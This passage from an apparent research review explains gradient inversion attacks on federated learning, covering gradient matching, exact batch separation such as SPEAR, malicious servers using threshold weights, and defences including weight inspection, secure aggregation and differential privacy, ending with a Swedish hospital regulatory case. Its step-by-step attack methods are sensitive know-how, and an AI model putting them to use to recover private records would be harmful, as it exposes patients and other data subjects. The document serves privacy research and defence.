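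They then attacked five newer image classifiers, trained on ImageNet at the usual 224×224 pixels. Only Swin-T leaked anything meaningful, and only coarse structure and colour. Its successor SwinV2-T, like ConvNeXt-T, gave weak traces of colour, while MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 gave almost pure noise. With a second image in the batch, the reconstruction from Swin-T also became noise. But when they adapted the first layers of both Swin models to 32×32 images, both leaked fully. Results on small images are therefore a poor guide to full-sized models, in either direction.

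The study has important gaps. It used one target per setting, and for the ImageNet tests that target was the one of five candidate images most vulnerable on Swin-T, which may have made Swin-T look worse than the other models. The probe doesn't work at 224×224 pixels, where it scored every model 0, including those that resisted. The ImageNet findings therefore depend on failed attacks, which the researchers judged partly by eye. The attacks used no learned priors, such as an image generator. The study also warns that common medical-imaging networks, which are small and take low-resolution images, resemble the ones that leaked, so its conclusions don't cover those networks.

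### Batches, local steps and trained weights

Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the conditions that Valadi and colleagues held fixed. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, they call the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". In their tests, reconstruction worked well only for batches under 30 and images smaller than 64×64 pixels. It also depended on how many training steps a participant took before sending an update. They scored images by LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. After four local steps on batches of four or eight images, every attack they tried scored above that threshold.

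Geiping and colleagues had found almost no loss of quality after 100 local steps on one image. The most likely reason for the disagreement is their learning rate of 0.0001. At that rate, the weights may have barely moved, so the summed gradients would be close to a multiple of the first one. Their test also used an untrained network, and Du and colleagues found that attacks succeeded only early in training. On one of their nine networks, the reconstructions were useless after about 15 rounds out of 100.

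Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, also found that trained networks were harder to attack, as were deeper networks and batches with repeated labels. A single image was harder to recover from the gradients of a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from those of a ResNet-18. They consider gradient matching the most practical kind of attack, because it needs only what the server already has, but they find its results unsatisfactory. They prove that the error bound grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. The proof assumes that the mismatch has a single lowest point, but even the one-weight example has two.

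Carletti, Foggia and colleagues reviewed 107 publications in *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) and agree that these attacks are highly sensitive to the set-up. They also warn that measures of image similarity often understate the privacy risk of an approximate reconstruction. A blurred face can score badly on similarity and still identify someone, so an LPIPS score above a cut-off such as 0.1 doesn't establish that an image is safe.

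### Attackers who already know what the pictures look like

An attacker with an image generator $G$ can search through its latent inputs $z$, as in the model inversion attacks on face recognisers, and keep the image $G(z)$ whose gradient best matches the observed gradient. Du and colleagues found that this worked better than plain matching on large images and batches, partly because the search space is much smaller.

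When an attack uses an image generator, it is less clear how much of the result comes from the private data. Guo and colleagues found that searching a fixed generator produces images with similar content but does not recover the originals. In tests by Du and colleagues, a generator trained on ordinary photographs did badly on guitars in art or cartoon styles. Even on familiar subjects, the attacks lost numbers and text, and they recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.

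Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker an extreme prior, the true image mixed with a known amount of noise. On small-image versions of ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the reconstruction was only as good as the starting point, which suggests that the gradient added little. On the two Swin models, the attack produced accurate reconstructions from any starting point.

That doesn't rule out the strongest attacks with learned priors. GradViT (Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 2022) recovers 224×224 images from the gradients of vision transformers, guiding the search with normalisation statistics from a separate network already trained on photographs. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that vision transformers leak more than convolutional networks. Valadi and colleagues, however, found that one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, was among the most resistant models they tested, though they acknowledge that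 their conclusions do not extend to GradViT.

### Missing information or a poor search

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, reject the pessimistic view of the attack even without learned priors. They argue that the true image is very probably the only one that fits the gradient, and that earlier attackers failed to find it. A small ResNet for handwritten digits has 4.9 million weights and its input has 784 pixels, so the gradient supplies over 6,000 equations for each unknown. In their tests, an earlier attack stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, while the true image stayed below 0.1 even with substantial noise added. The attack had therefore found no match at all, rather than a false match like the −3 in the one-weight example.

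Their own attack, FedLeak, matches only the largest entries of the gradient and damps steps that would overshoot. They report high-fidelity reconstructions under conditions drawn from a review of real federated-learning projects, with batches of up to 64, up to 12 local steps, and no access to normalisation statistics. But their participants use a learning rate of 0.0001, which again may make the local steps less of an obstacle.

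Valadi and colleagues think the information in the gradient limits reconstruction, but their probe doesn't rule out Fan's explanation. A unique answer can exist even when the mismatch doesn't guide a search from noise toward it, and a better search might still find it. Valadi and colleagues did not test FedLeak, and Fan and colleagues focused on older convolutional networks, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

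The disagreement matters most for hospitals. FedLeak's tests include images of skin lesions and of lung and colon tissue. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) had already reported recovering images from updates covering a full pass through a participant's data, at least for participants they class as high-risk. Valadi and colleagues object that this attack relies heavily on prior knowledge of how medical images are structured. But a hospital's scans have that structure, and an attacker is likely to know it.

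## Exact recovery from gradients, dishonest servers and defences

Gradient matching is a search that can get stuck. For some networks, the attacker can instead calculate the training records directly, because the gradient contains scaled copies of them.

### Dividing one gradient by another

A linear layer, also called a fully connected layer, consists of neurons that each multiply the input $x$ by a row of weights $W_i$ and add a bias $b_i$. For a single record, the gradients for neuron $i$ are

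$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i} = \delta_i\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. The weight gradient is the input times a factor, and the bias gradient is that factor, so dividing one by the other gives the input. (The clinic's classifier revealed its patient's age in the same way.)

For the record (0.6, 0.2) and a factor of −0.5, the weight gradient is (−0.3, −0.1), and dividing it by −0.5 returns the record exactly. If the batch also contains a second record, (0.1, 0.9), with a factor of 0.25, the weight gradients sum to (−0.275, 0.125) and the bias gradients to −0.25. The division then gives (1.1, −0.5), which is twice the first record minus the second. Every attack in this family has to separate such mixtures.

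Attackers get some help from ReLU, the function that usually follows a linear layer and replaces negative outputs with zero. If a neuron's output is negative for a record, its factor for that record is zero. A neuron that only one record activates therefore reveals that record, however large the batch.

The division recovers the input to the layer, which is the original record only if the layer is the first in the network. Most image classifiers have their linear layers at the end, where the input is a list of features that the earlier layers computed from the image.

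### Separating a batch without cheating

Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024) showed in *SPEAR* that an honest-but-curious server can sometimes separate a whole batch into its individual records. The gradient can be written as a table with one row per neuron. Every row is a mixture of the same $b$ records, so the table's rank is $b$, which gives the server the number of records. Infinitely many sets of $b$ vectors could produce the same table, but the zeros from ReLU distinguish the true set. Early in training, each record leaves about half the neurons inactive, so the factor that multiplies it is zero in about half the rows. A false set would need factors with far fewer zeros.

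The attack works as follows:

1. Split the table into any $b$ vectors, with a list of factors for each. These won't usually be the records.
2. Pick $b-1$ neurons at random, and find the combination of the factor lists that is zero at all of them.
3. Count the zeros at the other neurons. If one record left all the chosen neurons inactive, the combination is that record's true list of factors, up to scale, and about half of it is zero. Otherwise it is almost certainly a mixture with few zeros, and the server discards it.
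4. Repeat until there are $b$ good lists, use the bias gradient to set their scale, and solve for the records.

The chance that a record leaves all the chosen neurons inactive roughly halves with each record added to the batch. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 tries on average, and by the same formula a batch of 100 would take more than $10^{30}$.

In tests on a fully connected network, SPEAR recovered 99 out of 100 batches of 20 ImageNet photographs, at up to 720×720 pixels, in under three minutes per batch. It used no labels and no prior about what pictures look like. On a network with 200 neurons per layer, the success rate fell to 63% for batches of 24.

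The results were much worse on VGG16, a convolutional network. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered the features entering its first linear layer almost perfectly, but then had to search for images that would produce them. The images they found had an average LPIPS of 0.36, far above the 0.1 that Du and colleagues treat as the limit of recognisability.

Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR++*, replaced the random tries with a guided search for combinations that have many zeros. With 4,000 neurons per layer, they recovered every batch of 150 small images and 77% of batches of 210. The limit depends heavily on layer width. With 1,000 neurons, they recovered every batch of 65 but only 41% of batches of 100.

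SPEAR++ still produced good reconstructions for 92% of participants' updates when each participant took 75 local training steps (15 passes over 150 images in batches of 30). The learning rate was 0.01, a hundred times higher than in the tests where gradient matching still worked after many local steps.

Text is easier to separate because an attacker can test every word in a finite vocabulary. DAGER, an attack on language models that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, uses the low rank of the gradient to rule out wrong pieces of text. Each row of the gradient matrix is a linear combination of the inputs, so a candidate that is not a linear combination of those rows was not in the batch.

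All these attacks need a batch smaller than the number of values in each input. A photograph has thousands of values, but a table of patients may have only a dozen columns and thousands of rows, so a server generally has to act dishonestly to recover data from tables.

### Servers that choose the weights

A malicious server can choose weights that separate the records in a batch. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. Boenisch and colleagues set "trap weights" so that a neuron rarely activates and is therefore likely to respond to only one record in a batch. Fowl and colleagues instead make all the neurons in a layer measure the same quantity, such as a picture's brightness, but give each one a different threshold.

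Thresholds can separate the two records above. If every neuron adds the two values in a record, the sum is 0.8 for the first record and 1.0 for the second. Both records activate a neuron with a threshold of 0.7, so its gradients are the mixture (−0.275, 0.125) and −0.25. Only the second record activates a neuron with a threshold of 0.9, so that neuron's gradients are (0.025, 0.225) and 0.25. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves (−0.3, −0.1) and −0.5, and dividing as before returns the first record. The subtraction works because each record has the same factor at both neurons, which the server can arrange by choosing the weights in the later layers.

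Fowl and colleagues' attack requires knowing roughly how the measurements are distributed, so that few records fall between the same two thresholds. It also adds layers to the model, which participants can easily notice. In 2025, Diana and colleagues removed the need to know the distribution in advance by searching for the thresholds over several rounds of training. They recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet pictures from one batch in ten rounds.

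Their search stops when neighbouring thresholds are closer together than a distance the attacker has chosen. If two records are closer than that, the attacker unknowingly recovers a mixture of the two. A person can usually spot a mixture of two photographs, but a mixture of two rows in a table may look ordinary. If the two records' factors had been 0.5 and 0.25, the mixture would have been about (0.43, 0.43), which is a plausible record.

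### Reconstructions the attacker can check

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem with a test that certifies when the server has isolated a record. Between rounds, the server redraws the weights of the last layer at random, which changes every record's factor. If only one record lies between two neighbouring thresholds, subtraction gives a multiple of that record in both rounds. Suppose instead that both example records lie between them. In the first round, subtraction gives (−0.275, 0.125). In the next round, the factors might be −0.4 and 0.3, which gives (−0.21, 0.19). Neither result is a multiple of the other, so the server must have recovered a mixture.

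The full test places more thresholds inside the interval and checks whether the old result is a combination of the new ones. If it is, then with probability 1 each non-empty part of the interval contains exactly one record. The server can then recover each record exactly, up to rounding errors, along with the value the model should predict for it. The proof assumes that the records in the interval are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, so it doesn't cover intervals with more records than the table has columns.

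The test nevertheless produced no false records in the main experiment. The target was a participant with 2,048 Californian census records, training a small fully connected network to predict income. The attack recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds and certified them in the twelfth. The 2025 attack took 20 rounds, even with the ideal stopping distance, which a real attacker wouldn't know. After four rounds it had recovered nearly 1,000 true records, along with about 430 mixtures that the attacker couldn't distinguish from them. On records from smartphone motion sensors, rounding errors prevented both attacks from recovering every record.

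These results depend on the participant computing a single gradient over all its data in every round and training on whatever weights it receives without inspecting them. Diana and colleagues also tested participants who take several local steps, with 1,024 records, 30 rounds and a learning rate of 0.0001. After two steps per round, the attack recovered about 804 records and 182 false ones. After 40 steps, it recovered about 259 records and 27 false ones. Recovering a quarter of the dataset is still a serious leak, but the certificate no longer guarantees that any particular record is real.

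### Inspecting the model before training

A participant can examine the weights before sending anything back. Ordinary training gives neurons different weights, while attacks based on thresholds need neurons that all measure the same thing. Carletti and colleagues propose checking each linear layer for:

- neurons with nearly identical weights
- a weight table of unusually low rank
- weights that take only a few distinct values
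- biases in perfect order or at regular intervals.

If any of these checks fails, the participant stops and notifies the server. Carletti and colleagues published the checks before the verifiable attack appeared, but they should detect it easily because it gives all 1,000 neurons in the first layer the same weights. Scaling each neuron's weights by a different amount would make the neurons less alike, but the table of weights would still have rank 1.

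Some newer attacks leave no such pattern, because the server trains the malicious weights. One, SEER, picks out the record in a batch that has a secret property, such as being unusually dark, and reconstructs it with a decoder that only the server has. In another, Geminio, the attacker describes the target in words, such as "any weapons", and the altered model amplifies the loss on matching pictures so that they dominate the gradient.

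These attacks alter how the model behaves. In a test by Carletti and colleagues, the model's accuracy on a participant's own data collapsed when the server sent a manipulated version in round 150. They therefore have each participant save the model from the last round it joined and compare that model's loss on its own records with the loss of the model it has just received. They report that participants can detect all four attacks they studied, including SEER and Geminio. But a participant in its first round has no earlier model to compare against, and a phone that rarely takes part may have only a very old one.

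*Hear No Evil* (2025) concludes that, with suitable detection, malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical federated learning. That seems reasonable for hospitals that each control their own software, but it is less reassuring when the company that runs the server also writes the app that would do the detection.

### Hiding an update in a sum

Secure aggregation works well against an honest-but-curious server because it combines many small batches into a large one. If 100 participants each train on 20 records, the server receives a single gradient for 2,000 records, about ten times as many as in the largest batches in the SPEAR++ tests. Dimitrov and colleagues recommend secure aggregation for this reason.

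A malicious server can get around secure aggregation without breaking its cryptography. In LOKI, an attack that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, the server sends each participant a differently altered model, so that their gradients end up in separate parts of the sum and can still be told apart. Participants could block this attack by checking that they all received the same model.

That check would not stop every attack. Thresholds separate the records in a sum just as they do in a batch, provided the layer has enough neurons. Carletti and colleagues describe an attack by Shi and colleagues that recovers data under secure aggregation without changing the model's architecture. Secure aggregation therefore needs to be combined with weight inspection or noise.

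### Limiting reconstruction with noise

Differential privacy limits every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Suppose an attacker knows all the records except one, and their best guess at that record would be right with probability $\kappa$ before they see any output. It follows from the definition of $\epsilon$-differential privacy that

$$\Pr[\text{correct reconstruction}] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\kappa$$

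With 10,000 equally likely candidates and $\epsilon = 4$, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.01% to at most 0.55%. For a single yes-or-no attribute, the same $\epsilon$ could let an attacker who starts at 50% reach 98%. Noise that prevents reconstruction of a whole photograph may therefore give almost no protection to one sensitive column in a table.

The privacy losses also add up over rounds. Twelve rounds at $\epsilon = 4$ give a total of 48 by the simplest accounting, and the bound then allows an attack to succeed every time, even with 10,000 candidates. The participants have to add the noise themselves, or add it within secure aggregation, because noise that the server adds hides nothing from it. Developers usually use Gaussian noise, which gives a slightly weaker guarantee that can fail with a small probability.

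The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each record's gradient and then adds Gaussian noise. Bakarsky and colleagues describe SPEAR++ as robust to it, with good reconstructions for 75% of batches of 20. But their noise was far too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. With a maximum length of 2, one record can move the average of 20 gradients by 0.1, and hiding that takes noise of about 0.1 in every entry, whereas they used 0.0001. The attack's success against so little noise is not a failure of differential privacy.

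Adequate noise is expensive. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, analyse the cost for a simple class of models with a single lowest point of loss. If the learning rate $\eta$ is fixed, they bound the extra loss that remains after any amount of training by

$$\frac{\eta\, l\, a^2 \sigma^2}{2c}$$

Here $a$ is the maximum gradient length, $\sigma$ is the noise scale, and $l$ and $c$ describe how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the noise quadruples the bound. In Zhu and colleagues' 2019 experiments, adding enough noise to stop gradient matching lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points.

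Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so that the step still goes downhill. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest X-rays, they report a better balance of privacy and accuracy than earlier defences. However, the attacks they list all search for matching images, and their method doesn't have the guarantee above.

*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which each participant keeps private its classifier and a list of numbers from which a second network generates the rest of its model. The server receives only the second network's weights. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary federated learning.

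### A Swedish hospital project

Regulators have to judge these risks before anyone has measured them in a particular system. In 2022, two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, asked Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, for guidance on a pilot. They wanted to use federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

In *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023; "Federated machine learning between two care providers"), IMY concluded that each provider could probably lawfully train a model on its own patients' data. But the shared weights might "remember" personal data, so exchanging them could count as disclosing patient data to the other provider. Swedish law generally keeps such data secret, and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied. It added that the conclusion did not extend to all forms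 of federated learning.

The pilot used no real patient data, so the providers were assessing a possible leak. They estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks' work, and would succeed only in some cases.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* links the decision to gradient inversion, but IMY named membership inference and model inversion, and treated the other provider as the attacker. IMY's account of model inversion is also doubtful, because the procedure it describes finds only a class representative. The attacker adjusts an invented patient's details until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then concludes that this patient was probably in the training data.

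The central server would have been a stronger reason for caution, because it received each provider's weights separately. IMY did not analyse who was legally responsible for that server. The later attack on census records shows that a malicious server can recover data from tables, although recovery is harder when models train for several passes between exchanges, as the hospitals' models did.

Valadi and colleagues write that IMY's conclusion led the project to end without an extension. They add that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning if developers assess the specific risks. AI Sweden, the national AI centre that supported the pilot, followed it with LeakPro, a project on sharing data between regions while protecting patient confidentiality.
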